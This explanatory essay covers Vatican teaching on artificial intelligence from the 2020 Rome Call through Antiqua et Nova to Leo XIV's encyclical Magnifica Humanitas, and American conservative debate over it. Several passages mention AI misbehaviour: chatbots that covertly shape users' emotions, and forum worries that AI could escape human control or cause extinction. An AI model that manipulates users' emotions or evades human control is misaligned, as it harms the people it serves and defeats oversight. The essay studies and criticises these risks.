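# Catholic teaching on AI and the human person, and how the American right has received it

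## What the Vatican taught about AI from 2020 to 2025

Since 2020 the Vatican, the central government of the Catholic Church, has developed a teaching on artificial intelligence. It began with the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), a pledge open to companies, governments and religious leaders. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) then explained in philosophical terms how human intelligence differs from machine intelligence, and in May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. American conservatives, many of them Catholic, have since argued over how much of this teaching to accept. Much of the argument concerns what Church writers call anthropology, an account of what a human being is and is for.

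### Principles and kinds of document

In Catholic teaching, human dignity is the worth that every person has because God made human beings in his image. Nobody can earn or lose it. *Antiqua et Nova* teaches that people have this dignity in full even when they cannot use their abilities, and gives the examples of an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person in pain.

Catholic social teaching, or social doctrine, applies this idea to society, work and politics. It began in 1891 with Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers. Subsidiarity, one of two principles that matter especially for AI, holds that larger bodies should support families, communities and associations without taking over what these can do for themselves. For example, a school and its parents can decide whether pupils use a chatbot, but governments have to negotiate a treaty on weapons. The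 principle therefore limits governments and also gives them responsibilities. *Antiqua et Nova* assigns tasks to everyone from individual users to international organisations.

The universal destination of goods is the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone, which limits private ownership without abolishing it. Leo XIII had already written that God gave the earth to the whole human race, and that this does not prevent people from owning parts of it.

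The documents differ in authority. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope, authoritative for Catholics but not in itself an infallible definition. Catholics generally have more room to disagree with its practical judgments, such as those on a particular economic policy, than with its moral principles. A note comes from a Vatican department and ranks lower, although papal approval strengthens it. Notes from the doctrinal office often correct an error, but the commentary *AI and the Vatican* points out that *Antiqua et Nova* was not written to do that. In a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, the ethicist Filipović describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI.

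The word "declaration" is confusing because the doctrinal office uses it for some of its weightier texts, such as *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), on human dignity. The Rome Call is a declaration only in the everyday sense, a joint statement by a Vatican academy and outside partners. It defines no doctrine, and its force comes from its signatories' promises.

### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics, conceived and promoted the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The published text names no individual drafter. The first five parties signed on 28 February 2020. The Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) lists the people who signed for them: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Paola Pisano for the Italian government.

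The Call's wording is strikingly secular for a Vatican initiative. It rests human dignity on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and never mentions God, which made it easy for a software company or a Buddhist leader to sign. It coins one term, "algor-ethics", for the idea that developers should build ethics into an algorithm from the start of its design. It sets out what that involves in six principles, each only a line long, so most of the examples here are added for illustration.

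- Transparency: AI systems must be explainable. A bank whose software refuses a loan should be able to tell the applicant what counted against her.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of everyone. The Call itself mentions tools for people with cognitive disabilities and offline services for the elderly.
- Responsibility: somebody answers for what the machine does. A hospital cannot excuse a wrong diagnosis by pointing at the program.
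- Impartiality: systems must not create bias or act on it, as a hiring program does if it marks down applicants for their race or sex.
- Reliability: systems must work dependably. A scanner that reads X-rays well in the laboratory should also read them well in a rural clinic.
- Security and privacy: a company that stores people's conversations with a chatbot must keep them safe from thieves and respect their confidentiality.

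The Rome Call gained more supporters after its launch. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, according to Cisco, which itself joined in April 2024. Vatican News (2024) reported the endorsement of Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury and the senior bishop of the Anglican Communion. In July 2024, sixteen more signatories joined in Hiroshima, at an event that the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) describes as bringing together eleven world religions. The chip maker Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and the business-software company Salesforce in October, when the Rome Call (2025) named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as its earlier technology signatories. Most of the companies that build the leading AI models are not on that list. Fortune (2020) noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon were absent on the first day.

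In the 2020 text, the signatories "express their desire to work together" to promote the six principles. A later summary on the organisers' website, the Rome Call's *The call*, is firmer and commits them to "follow and comply with" the principles. Neither version provides for inspections, progress reports or penalties. But the Call asks governments for new regulation, especially of risky technologies such as facial recognition, so it evidently does not treat a pledge as enough.

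No study has measured whether Rome Call signatories behave differently, but there is good evidence on a similar promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies, including IBM and Salesforce, scored zero on protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model.

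A company can score zero because it disclosed nothing, even if it did act, and some of the eleven build few models of their own. Still, Wang and colleagues found that even the White House commitments, which were more specific than the Rome Call's principles, were too vague to check and had no monitoring mechanism. Engineers, customers and bishops can use a pledge like the Call as a shared vocabulary and quote it to a company that has signed it, but they cannot use it to detect a breach or make the company choose an expensive principle over a profitable product.

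Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, told reporters in May 2026 that technology giants would "manipulate" and "bypass" any code of ethics, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026). He wanted the rules to rest on a Christian view of the human being, which the Vatican had set out in detail in 2025.

### *Antiqua et Nova* and the argument about intelligence

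Two Vatican departments, known as dicasteries, issued *Antiqua et Nova* on 28 January 2025. One is the doctrinal office, and the other is responsible for culture and education. Pope Francis had approved the text two weeks earlier. It has 117 paragraphs, and the argument about intelligence fills most of the first 35.

The argument starts from John McCarthy's definition of AI. In proposing the 1956 workshop that launched the field, the computer scientist described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The Turing test is also based on behaviour, and counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The two dicasteries accept that AI often rivals or surpasses people in speed and skill. But they object that the test covers only certain intellectual tasks, leaving out emotion, creativity and moral or religious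 sensibility, and that it does not cover how the machine arrives at its answers.

The first half of that complaint is a little unfair to Alan Turing, whose imagined examiner could ask about anything, including poetry. The second half is the one that matters, because if intelligence is a kind of act and not just a result, we can't tell whether a machine has it by checking that its results match a human's.

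The Vatican's account of human intelligence draws on Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who described two ways in which the one human intelligence works. *Ratio* is step-by-step reasoning, and *intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth. A student uses *ratio* when she works through a geometry proof line by line, and *intellectus* when she simply sees that a whole is greater than its part. The direct grasp has to come first, because reasoning needs something to start from. In a footnote, the dicasteries attribute "calculative thinking" to machines, which seems to resemble *ratio* in a limited way. They do not attribute anything like *intellectus* to machines.

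The dicasteries then place this intelligence within a whole human life. In their account, body and soul form a single nature, so people come to know the world through their senses and experiences. An illness or a reconciliation can teach them things that no dataset contains. People also learn with and from one another, and they seek truth for its own sake, including the truth about God. An AI system is trained on records of human experience but has not had those experiences itself. The dicasteries conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

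Better AI could prove some of the claims in *Antiqua et Nova* wrong. The document says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, and it relies on AI's lack of a body, an argument that looks less decisive once AI systems control robots. But a footnote says that even a future artificial general intelligence, meaning a single system able to do any intellectual task a human can, would "remain functional in nature". Because this is meant to hold however intelligent the system appeared, no test result could overturn it.

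The "never" depends on the premise that human beings transcend the material world through the soul, and that intellect and free will belong to the soul. The dicasteries cite Aquinas and the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, in support of this premise, but do not try to prove it to an unbeliever. A materialist would deny it, holding that thinking is something physical matter does when suitably organised, in brains and perhaps elsewhere. A materialist could still accept much of the rest. Many people who do not believe in souls think that human understanding depends on having a body and growing up among other people. They would conclude that today's systems lack understanding, but leave open whether a machine with a body and a history might one day acquire it.

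*Antiqua et Nova* also gives a moral reason for caring how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is only the performance of tasks, people may start to value one another by the tasks they can perform, and so value the unborn, the unconscious and the frail less. For the same reason, the document criticizes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human condition. It says transhumanism treats the body as an obstacle, when the body is part of who a person is.

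The dicasteries say that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud is a grave wrong. They also call it immoral to use AI to deceive people in education or in personal relationships, including sexual ones. They hold that AI can simulate empathy but cannot feel it, and they worry most about children, who may learn from chatbots to treat other people as dispensers of answers. They do welcome AI that helps people form real friendships.

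The Vatican grants that AI can raise productivity and create jobs, but it objects when employers use AI to deskill workers or watch them constantly. It also quotes Francis against making the steady replacement of human work a goal of technical progress. Catholic teaching values work for more than wages, as a way for people to grow and contribute to a common life. A society that cuts human labour wherever a machine is cheaper has given in to what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, deciding personal, social and economic questions by efficiency, control and profit alone. The dicasteries do not say what a company should do when a competitor automates first, and conservative critics with an interest in economics have commented extensively on such gaps.

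The strictest rule concerns weapons. Francis had called for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without direct human intervention. The dicasteries repeat his statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and add that such weapons undermine the principle of war as a last resort by making war easier to start. They take seriously some AI researchers' fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival, but consider malicious human users the more pressing danger.

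### Leo XIV before his encyclical

Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, the first pope from the United States. On 10 May, two days after his election, he told them why he had taken the name Leo. In *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, Leo XIV (2025) said he had several reasons, but the main one was that Leo XIII had addressed "the social question" during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now faced another industrial revolution and developments in AI that pose new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

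The comparison commits him to positions on wages and workers' associations as well as sympathy for workers. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII rejected the idea that a wage is just whenever both sides have agreed to it. He argued that a man must work to live, and that a worker who accepts bad terms out of need is a victim of force. A just wage, he wrote, must be enough to support a "frugal and well-behaved" worker. He also defended workers' associations as a natural right that the state may not simply abolish, and told governments to protect them without running them.

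Free-market conservatives and trade unionists can both quote *Rerum Novarum* accurately, because Leo XIII also firmly defended property. He condemned socialism outright, called private ownership inviolable and warned against excessive taxation. To narrow the gulf between rich and poor, he wanted to help as many workers as possible become owners.

The parallel with AI is closest on concentrated power. Leo XIII complained that a few very rich men had laid a yoke on the labouring poor, and *Antiqua et Nova* warns about a few powerful companies controlling AI. The parallel is weaker on workers' bargaining power. Leo XIII wrote that capital cannot do without labour, but *Antiqua et Nova* says that human labour may lose its economic value. If that happened, a just wage and a strong union would protect far fewer people.

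Leo XIV returned to AI repeatedly over the next year. On 17 June 2025, he told a meeting on AI and corporate governance that AI is above all a tool, and that access to data, however vast, is not intelligence. He was especially concerned about young people's intellectual and neurological development (Leo XIV, 2025, *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference*). On 13 September, he told theologians that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI is not enough, because ethics has to rest on an understanding of what a human being is (Leo XIV, 2025, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to Participants in the Seminar*).

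In a message dated 3 November 2025, Leo XIV told a forum of AI developers in Rome that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity" (Catholic News Agency, 2025). He urged them to cultivate moral discernment, an appeal that met with some mockery. The message ends with a hope for AI that is "intelligent, relational and guided by love" (Leo XIV, 2025). The word "relational" is looser than *Antiqua et Nova* permits, because that document denies that a machine can have real relationships. The most likely explanation is that Leo was encouraging engineers and wrote less carefully than a doctrinal office would.

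Leo XIV (2026) returned to the stricter line in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, dated 24 January 2026. He warned that chatbots which are always available and excessively "affectionate" can covertly shape people's emotions. He criticised the hold of "a handful of companies" over the technology. He also called for clear labels on content that AI has generated or altered, and for regulation to protect people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots.

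## Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, work and power

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. It was published on 25 May, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The pope spoke at the launch, which Cusimano Love calls unprecedented in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). She is a political scientist at the Catholic University of America who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, and she writes as a supporter.

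Leo restates Catholic social teaching in the encyclical's first two chapters. The third is about AI, the fourth about truth, work and freedom, and the fifth about war and peace.

### Babel and Jerusalem

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with two building projects from the Bible. Paragraph 7 retells the story of the Tower of Babel, whose builders wanted to reach the heavens and make a name for themselves. They had "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and Leo counts that uniformity among their faults. They planned without God and ended up scattered and unable to understand one another.

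In paragraph 8 Leo turns to Nehemiah, a Jew in the service of the Persian king, who returned to Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile and found its walls in ruins. Nehemiah prayed, inspected the damage in silence and gave each family a section of wall to rebuild. Leo stresses that Nehemiah listened to people and "did not impose solutions from above".

Both stories are about ambitious construction, but the projects differ in who takes part and whom the work serves. Leo is therefore not asking readers to choose for or against technology, which he says in paragraph 4 is not in itself hostile to humanity and has greatly improved living conditions. Other details in the biblical account also suit his argument. The king gave Nehemiah permission and timber from the royal forest, so local families did the building while a larger power supplied what they lacked, which is roughly a government's role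 under subsidiarity. When poor families complained that they had mortgaged their fields to richer neighbours, Nehemiah made the creditors give the fields back.

Leo thinks the AI industry currently looks more like Babel. In paragraph 5 he observes that states used to guide innovation, but private and often transnational companies now drive it, some with more resources than many governments. He adds in paragraph 6 that most people are watching from a distance and hoping for the best.

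He also writes in paragraph 9 that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it", and he returns to the point in paragraph 104. He therefore rejects the common view that only the use of technology can be good or bad. For example, if a video app earns money from advertising, its engineers train it to favour whatever keeps people watching, and this design affects even a teenager who opens the app with the best intentions. She keeps some freedom, since Leo's list includes users, but she makes her choices after investors and engineers have made theirs.

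In paragraph 10 Leo calls the danger the "Babel syndrome", which includes an "idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak" and the reduction of people to data and performance. In the third chapter he connects this with the technocratic paradigm, the habit of judging everything by efficiency, control and profit that Francis had criticised. AI suits that habit unusually well, because developers train a system to raise a score. A hospital can easily score nurses on patients seen per hour but not on the ten minutes one of them spent with a frightened man, so a manager who relies on the score will tend to treat those minutes as waste.

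### What AI is, and who answers for it

In paragraph 98, Leo describes current AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. This is a fair account of how companies make large language models. Engineers choose the structure, the data and the training method, and training then sets billions of numbers that no engineer writes by hand. As a result, Leo says, the inner workings of these systems remain largely unknown, even to the people who make them.

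Readers who worry that AI could escape human control noticed the wording. One commenter on *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the pope had taken the metaphor from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The comparison is common among AI researchers, so he could have found it elsewhere.

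Commenters there also complained that the pope left out the risk of human extinction. One suggested that he had to, because an AI takeover would not fit the Christian belief in the Second Coming. That seems unlikely, since *Antiqua et Nova* took the same risk seriously only sixteen months earlier. But the complaint has some merit. If nobody designed a system's inner workings, nobody can be sure what it will do when it becomes much more capable. Many safety researchers start from this premise. Leo accepts it too, but uses it mainly to argue for vigilance and human responsibility.

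Leo does not conclude from the word "grows" that the resulting AI has a mind like ours. In paragraph 99, he stays close to *Antiqua et Nova* on what separates human from machine intelligence. That distinction explains his concern in paragraph 100 about simulated friendship. A chatbot can produce what a friend would say at any hour, without getting tired or needing anything in return. A lonely person who gets used to that may find it harder to put up with real friends, who are sometimes busy or annoyed.

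In paragraphs 102 to 105, Leo insists that people must answer for what AI systems do, and that the systems must be transparent enough to make this possible. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he said at the launch that he had been moved partly by hearing of algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security because of "data tainted by prejudice and injustice".

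The law has long held people accountable for things whose workings are largely unknown to them, which is a precedent for demanding accountability for AI systems. A dog's owner has to answer for a bite even though he cannot say what went on in the dog's head, because he chose to keep the dog and let it off the lead. A company that uses an AI system likewise chose to use it, and decided how thoroughly to test it and whether an employee could overrule it. The comparison is weaker when the injured person needs an explanation. A man bitten by a dog mostly wants his medical bills paid, but a woman turned down for a job by an algorithm also wants to know why, which compensation does not provide. If the company cannot find out why either, the demand for transparency gives it a reason not to use that system for that decision.

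In paragraph 106 Leo asks for a slower pace of adoption, which gives people time to notice harm and institutions time to respond. A company would find this hard to do alone. Boston College's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) quotes a management professor who says that "even firms that agree on safety principles face commercial pressure to defect". If he is right, an appeal to conscience will slow only the most conscientious companies, and the others will take their customers. A slower pace then depends on rules that bind all competitors, and Leo calls for "adequate regulatory tools" in paragraph 5.

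### Alignment and control

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. It raises the technical problem of how to make a system reliably follow any chosen set of values, and the political problem of who chooses them. Leo's criticism in paragraph 107 concerns the political problem. He warns that whoever controls AI will build their own moral outlook into it, as "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". A more moral AI, he writes, "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few".

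Suppose a woman whose father is dying asks a chatbot about assisted suicide. The chatbot might present it as one option among several, steer her towards palliative care or decline to discuss it. Developers shape that response in training by rewarding the kinds of answer they approve of. She has no way of knowing that a different company's chatbot, or the same company's a year earlier, would have answered differently. Newspapers and teachers have moral views too, but people usually know roughly where a newspaper stands, and no newspaper talks privately with so many people about their own lives.

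*Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026), a commentary from ICLRS, a law-and-religion centre at Brigham Young University, takes this to mean that it is not enough to "moralize" the machine. Leo's point is that successful alignment would make control over AI more valuable, because whoever held that control could spread a moral outlook more dependably. He is not saying that alignment is useless, and an AI system with no moral limits would be worse than one with a company's limits.

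It is less clear who should choose instead. The more consistent reading of Leo is that wide participation protects people from domination by a few and lets them correct mistakes, but does not guarantee that they will choose well. He cannot mean that majority support makes values right, because in his view human dignity does not depend on anyone's agreement. A large majority might well prefer a chatbot that contradicts Catholic teaching on abortion, for example.

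In paragraph 108 Leo treats data as a shared good, extending the universal destination of goods from land and factories to information. The case for this is fairly strong, since millions of people wrote the text that language models learn from, most of them with no thought of AI, and no company could have produced it alone. As with land, a company might own its model and still owe the public something, perhaps access for researchers or cheap services for poor countries, though the principle does not settle how much. Applying it to medical records and private messages also requires some care, because a patient may reasonably not want her data shared with anybody.

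The next paragraph applies three other principles of social teaching. Leo writes that the common good requires "naming the new monopolies of AI". Subsidiarity means that communities must keep the ability "to make choices and corrections", which ICLRS contrasts with mere oversight after the fact. A school district would have that ability if it could change how a tutoring program works, rather than only send in complaints. Solidarity means recognising the "hidden, often exploited workers" on whom AI depends, including people who label data or screen violent images all day to train models not to produce them.

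### Disarming AI

The encyclical's best-known phrase, in paragraph 110, is its call to disarm AI. Leo writes that this means freeing AI from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he sees in business and culture as well as among armies. Companies and countries, he argues, are racing for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets in order to dominate. Disarming AI also means freeing technology from monopoly control and opening it to debate. Leo says that to disarm "does not mean rejecting technology".

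At the launch, Leo compared AI with nuclear energy, another powerful technology that he thinks needs moral judgment and public control. The comparison shows how serious he thinks the matter is but gives little practical guidance. Inspectors can count warheads and treaties can limit their number, but nobody can count AI in the same way because anyone with the files can copy a model, and the same model can write malware or help a doctor. Leo wants to change what people build AI for and who controls it, and does not propose reducing the amount of it.

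Leo says of AI that "merely regulating it is insufficient", and a good practical reason to agree is that regulation can favour the largest companies. If a government required an expensive licence for every advanced model, the models might become safer, but the largest companies could afford the licence most easily and might end up with even more control.

The two parts of disarmament can also conflict. Governments usually fight monopolies by encouraging competition, and more competitors may well mean a faster race. The quickest way to slow a race would be to let two or three companies agree to slow down together, which would strengthen their hold on the market. Leo could answer that both problems come from the belief that whoever has the most powerful technology has earned the right to rule, a belief he calls for discrediting in paragraph 110. But that paragraph gives a competition regulator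 no guidance on whether to allow a safety agreement between rivals.

### Transhumanism and human limits

Paragraphs 115 to 128 discuss the ideas behind some of the companies' ambitions. Transhumanists hope that technology will overcome ageing, forgetfulness and perhaps death. Posthumanists go further and expect humans to merge with machines or be replaced by them. Cusimano Love links the passage to Elon Musk's remark that humanity may be the "biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a larger one) for digital superintelligence. In the 2014 post she cites, though, Musk said he hoped this was not so.

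Leo objects mainly to what happens to the people with the most limits. If being slow, dependent or forgetful is a defect, then a person who is all three to a great degree looks very defective. Someone who thinks this way may not intend cruelty, but he will find it harder to explain why a man with advanced dementia deserves as much care as a brilliant engineer, and harder still once the engineer can buy improvements that the man cannot.

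A transhumanist could reasonably reply that doctors treat blindness as a defect and nobody accuses them of despising the blind. People can want to cure a condition while believing that everyone who has it is of equal worth, and wanting to slow ageing might be no different. To answer this, Leo needs to distinguish healing, which restores what a human body can normally do, from enhancement, which treats normal human life as the thing that needs fixing. The distinction is clear enough for a cataract operation or an uploaded mind, but much less clear for a drug that gives a healthy 80-year-old the memory she had at 40. Leo's argument is therefore more persuasive as a warning about attitudes than as a test for particular treatments.

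He also makes a religious argument. Christians hope to become more than they are now, but through grace, a gift from God, rather than through engineering. Leo calls this the authentic "more than human". An unbeliever has no reason to accept this argument, but could still accept the one about dementia.

### Work

Leo applies the same view of the person to employment in paragraphs 148 to 156. Some people in the technology industry expect AI to replace much human work and propose that governments pay everyone an income. Leo holds that income support cannot replace employment, because work gives people not only a wage but also the chance to develop their abilities and contribute to other people's lives.

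This argument is compatible with unemployment benefits, since people who lose their jobs still have to eat, but it counts against treating those benefits as a full substitute for work. Leo discusses families and young people in the same part of the encyclical, under the heading "the social conditions for hope", which suggests why he thinks the loss of work harms more than the individual. A couple in their twenties who don't expect either of them to ever find steady work may put off marriage and children, whatever the government pays them.

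The argument is weakest where it moves from work to employment. A father who looks after his children full-time works, and so does a retired teacher who helps at a food bank. Both develop their abilities and contribute to other people's lives without a wage. A government income that let millions more people live like this might serve the purposes of work well. The evidence from people who lose their jobs is mostly discouraging, since many become unhappy and isolated. But they live in societies where nearly everyone else has a job, so their experience may be a poor guide to a society where few people do.

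Leo also tells employers that profit does not justify systematically sacrificing jobs. The word "systematically" leaves room for a bakery that buys a better oven and needs one baker fewer, but not for a business that treats every job as a cost to remove as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply. Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* mainly addressed the terms on which employers hire people, whereas Leo XIV has had to ask whether they will hire people at all.

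### An example: a model that chooses whom to dismiss

After buying an AI system that can settle routine claims, a hypothetical insurance company with 400 claims handlers decides to dismiss 150 people. To choose them, it uses a second model that ranks the staff by their records. A 58-year-old woman near the bottom of the ranking settles fewer claims than her colleagues, partly because her manager gives her the difficult ones.

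Paragraphs 102 to 105 apply to the ranking. Somebody at the company has to take responsibility for each dismissal, so "the model selected you" is not an acceptable answer. To take that responsibility seriously, a manager would have to know why the woman ranked low, hear her side and be free to change the result. In her case, a ten-minute conversation would expose the mistake. If nobody can find out why the model ranks people as it does, the company should not use it to choose whom to dismiss. The company could still use software to gather records for a manager to read.

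Paragraphs 152 to 156 apply to the 150 dismissals, and the company's reasons for them matter. If it is already very profitable and plans to repeat the cuts every year until hardly anyone is left, it is doing what Leo condemns. Generous severance pay would make this less harsh but not right, because income cannot replace employment. If the company is losing money and would otherwise close, eliminating all 400 jobs, the rule does not forbid the cuts.

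The company could pass either test and fail the other. Managers might interview all 400 people and choose fairly, but the dismissals could still be unjustified because the company had no need to make them. Or the cuts might be necessary, but the method of choosing whom to dismiss grossly unfair.

Leo's principles leave much to what Catholics call prudence, the virtue of judging well in particular circumstances. They do not specify how low profits must fall before cuts become acceptable, or whether the company should retrain 100 people for a year or 50 people for two. They also do not settle the hardest version of the case, in which the company is healthy today but a rival has already automated and will undercut it within three years. A manager who keeps everyone on may destroy more jobs in the end than one who dismisses 60 people now. Two Catholics who both accept the encyclical could disagree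 about what that company should do, and about whether the law should decide for it.

### Weapons and lethal decisions

Leo leaves less to prudential judgment in the fifth chapter. "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable", he writes in paragraph 198, rejecting the hope that more precise weapons will make wars cleaner. In paragraph 200, as Cusimano Love explains, Leo sets three requirements for military AI. Responsibility must be traceable to human beings and not disappear into "the machine". Human control over any use of force must be "effective, self-aware and responsible". Countries must agree on a shared framework to curb the technological arms race.

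The words "effective" and "self-aware" in the second requirement rule out more than fully autonomous weapons. Suppose an AI system proposes a target every 20 seconds and an officer approves each one. The army has kept control on paper because a human being authorises every strike, but the officer has no time to check whether a building is a barracks or a school, and after the first hour he probably approves everything. His control is neither effective nor self-aware. To meet the requirement, the army would have to slow the system down and give him information from an independent source, losing some of the speed for which it bought the system.

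A government could adopt the first two requirements on its own, but the third needs its rivals' agreement. Leo's view of deterrence makes the wait for that agreement harder for governments. In paragraph 194 he calls it an "erroneous belief" that nuclear deterrence is indispensable for security, so he is unlikely to accept deterrence with AI.

Some news outlets reported that Leo had also overturned the just war tradition, Christian thought on when a war can be justified and how soldiers must fight it. Cusimano Love replies that this goes too far. Leo criticises the theory as outdated, but he keeps a narrow right of self-defence. His second requirement is also hardest to meet in defence. A warship under attack from dozens of missiles may have only seconds to respond, and its crew may have to let a computer fire the interceptors. A human decision to switch the system on, for a limited time and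 against missiles only, might count as effective control, but the case is much weaker for a system that searches for people to attack.

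## Conservatives divided over what AI is and does to people

Few American conservatives disputed Leo's claim that a machine is not a person, but they disagreed over whether he had shown why and whether he understood how chatbots affect their users. Much of the argument took place in First Things, a New York journal of religion and public life with many Catholic writers. In January 2025 it had published "A Future for the Family", a conservative statement calling for technology policy that serves families.

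### What the encyclical is about

The Catholic philosopher Joshua Hochschild argues in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas Refounds Catholic Social Teaching* that the encyclical's main point is in its first two chapters, on the history and principles of social teaching, and that AI is not really its subject. Some readers found those chapters trying. Popes have built up Catholic social teaching one document at a time since 1891, and Hochschild cites the scholar Russell Hittinger's complaint that it juxtaposes statements without joining them into an argument. Hochschild thinks Leo supplies what was missing by explaining that when the Church teaches about society, it joins other people in "shared discernment" of new circumstances.

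Hochschild calls social teaching "cultural risk management". New technology enlarges the consequences of sin, and the Church tends to state a principle only once something people took for granted has become fragile. Nobody needed a principle to protect conversation between friends, for example, until companies began to sell a substitute for it. His reading explains the encyclical's length and structure well. But a theory of how to discern does not determine what to conclude about AI, and Hochschild says it will take years to know whether the encyclical has a legacy.

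Another essay, First Things' *In Magnifica Humanitas, Leo Defends the Human Person*, says the deeper subject is what a human being is. It argues that if consciousness is only information processing, then death is a technical defect and the body is obsolete hardware. It adds that people who believe this will always find humanity out of date, because they measure it by what machines do best. The essay also disagrees with conservatives who long for a time before modern technology, and notes that Leo praises entrepreneurs.

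Leah Libresco Sargeant develops the point about human worth furthest. *Worth Beyond Our Works*, published in First Things, begins with Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997. When a machine mastered a skill, people used to think less of the skill rather than less of themselves. Sargeant doubts they can keep doing so, because the defeats now come too quickly and in too many fields. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the result drew little attention.

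Sargeant predicts that people may remember *Magnifica Humanitas* as a pro-life encyclical as much as one about AI. She says defenders of abortion and euthanasia point to what the unborn and the very old cannot do. An adult may start to judge himself the same way when a machine does his work better and more cheaply. Leo calls the idea that people must earn their worth "particularly insidious". Both he and Sargeant answer that God's love gives worth to people who can do nothing to repay it.

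She also predicts that people who can no longer base their identity on achievement, and who do not believe in God, may base it on sex, nation or race, and then look for someone to rank below them. The Israeli computer scientist Moshe Koppel is more optimistic and expects people whose jobs disappear to look to religion for purpose, according to First Things' *AI as Liberation*. Both outcomes are plausible, but no one could tell which was more common until large numbers of people had lost their work.

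*Leo Defends the Human Person* closes with a list of things machines cannot do, such as repent, love and contemplate beauty. The list is an odd way to defend human worth if worth does not depend on ability, since a newborn baby cannot repent either.

Catholic Insight (2026) explains that people who deny robots can be persons don't think passing or failing a test changes whether something is a person. On this view, a robot could be completely convincing and still not be a person, just as an actress playing Lady Macbeth is not Lady Macbeth. A baby is a person because of the kind of being it is, and its abilities are only signs of that kind. *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, from the Theopolis Institute, a Protestant study centre, goes further and criticises Christians who "desperately attempt to prove" that AI does not understand or reason. Its writer thinks they have accepted Silicon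 Valley's assumption that people and machines belong on one scale.

This protects human dignity however capable machines become, but it provides no way to tell what kind of being something is. Nobody needs to ask this about babies, since they have human parents. The claim that a machine is the wrong kind of thing needs a separate argument.

### Whether a machine could understand

Jay Richards, a Catholic at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that computers handle symbols by rule and never understand what they mean. In *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, Richards (2026) uses a well-known thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the book prescribes and passes them back. His answers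 could be perfect even though he wouldn't understand any of the questions or answers.

Searle's critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a person understands English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 1980, so the Chinese Room gives Richards a good reason for doubt but not a proof.

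A few weeks before the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a philosopher made a more unusual argument in Public Discourse (2025), an online journal linked to the Witherspoon Institute in Princeton. He had been teaching a seminar on angels, and he worried that he denied that machines have minds out of prejudice against anything unlike a human being. To guard against this, he turned to Aquinas's treatise on the angels, who have no bodies, for an account of intelligence that also fits a mind as different from ours as possible.

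Aquinas held that to understand a thing is to grasp its nature. A person who sees particular horses comes to understand what a horse is. Angels grasp such natures all at once, while human beings need long inquiry. Both also have a will, because thinking about something is a purposeful act. The philosopher concludes that any mind must be free to get beyond its particular impressions to the nature of things, and free to set and order its own purposes. He says that a language model has neither freedom, because it recombines what people have written without trying to grasp the world, and it wants nothing. He compares its output to an echo in a cave.

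This argument has an advantage over any that relies on AI's lack of a body, because it would apply equally to a robot. But Aquinas held that angels, whose minds are far better than ours, also only simulate the sounds of speech when they appear to people. Imitation speech therefore doesn't show whether a speaker has a mind, and the conclusion depends on the claims about grasping and purpose, which the author mostly asserts.

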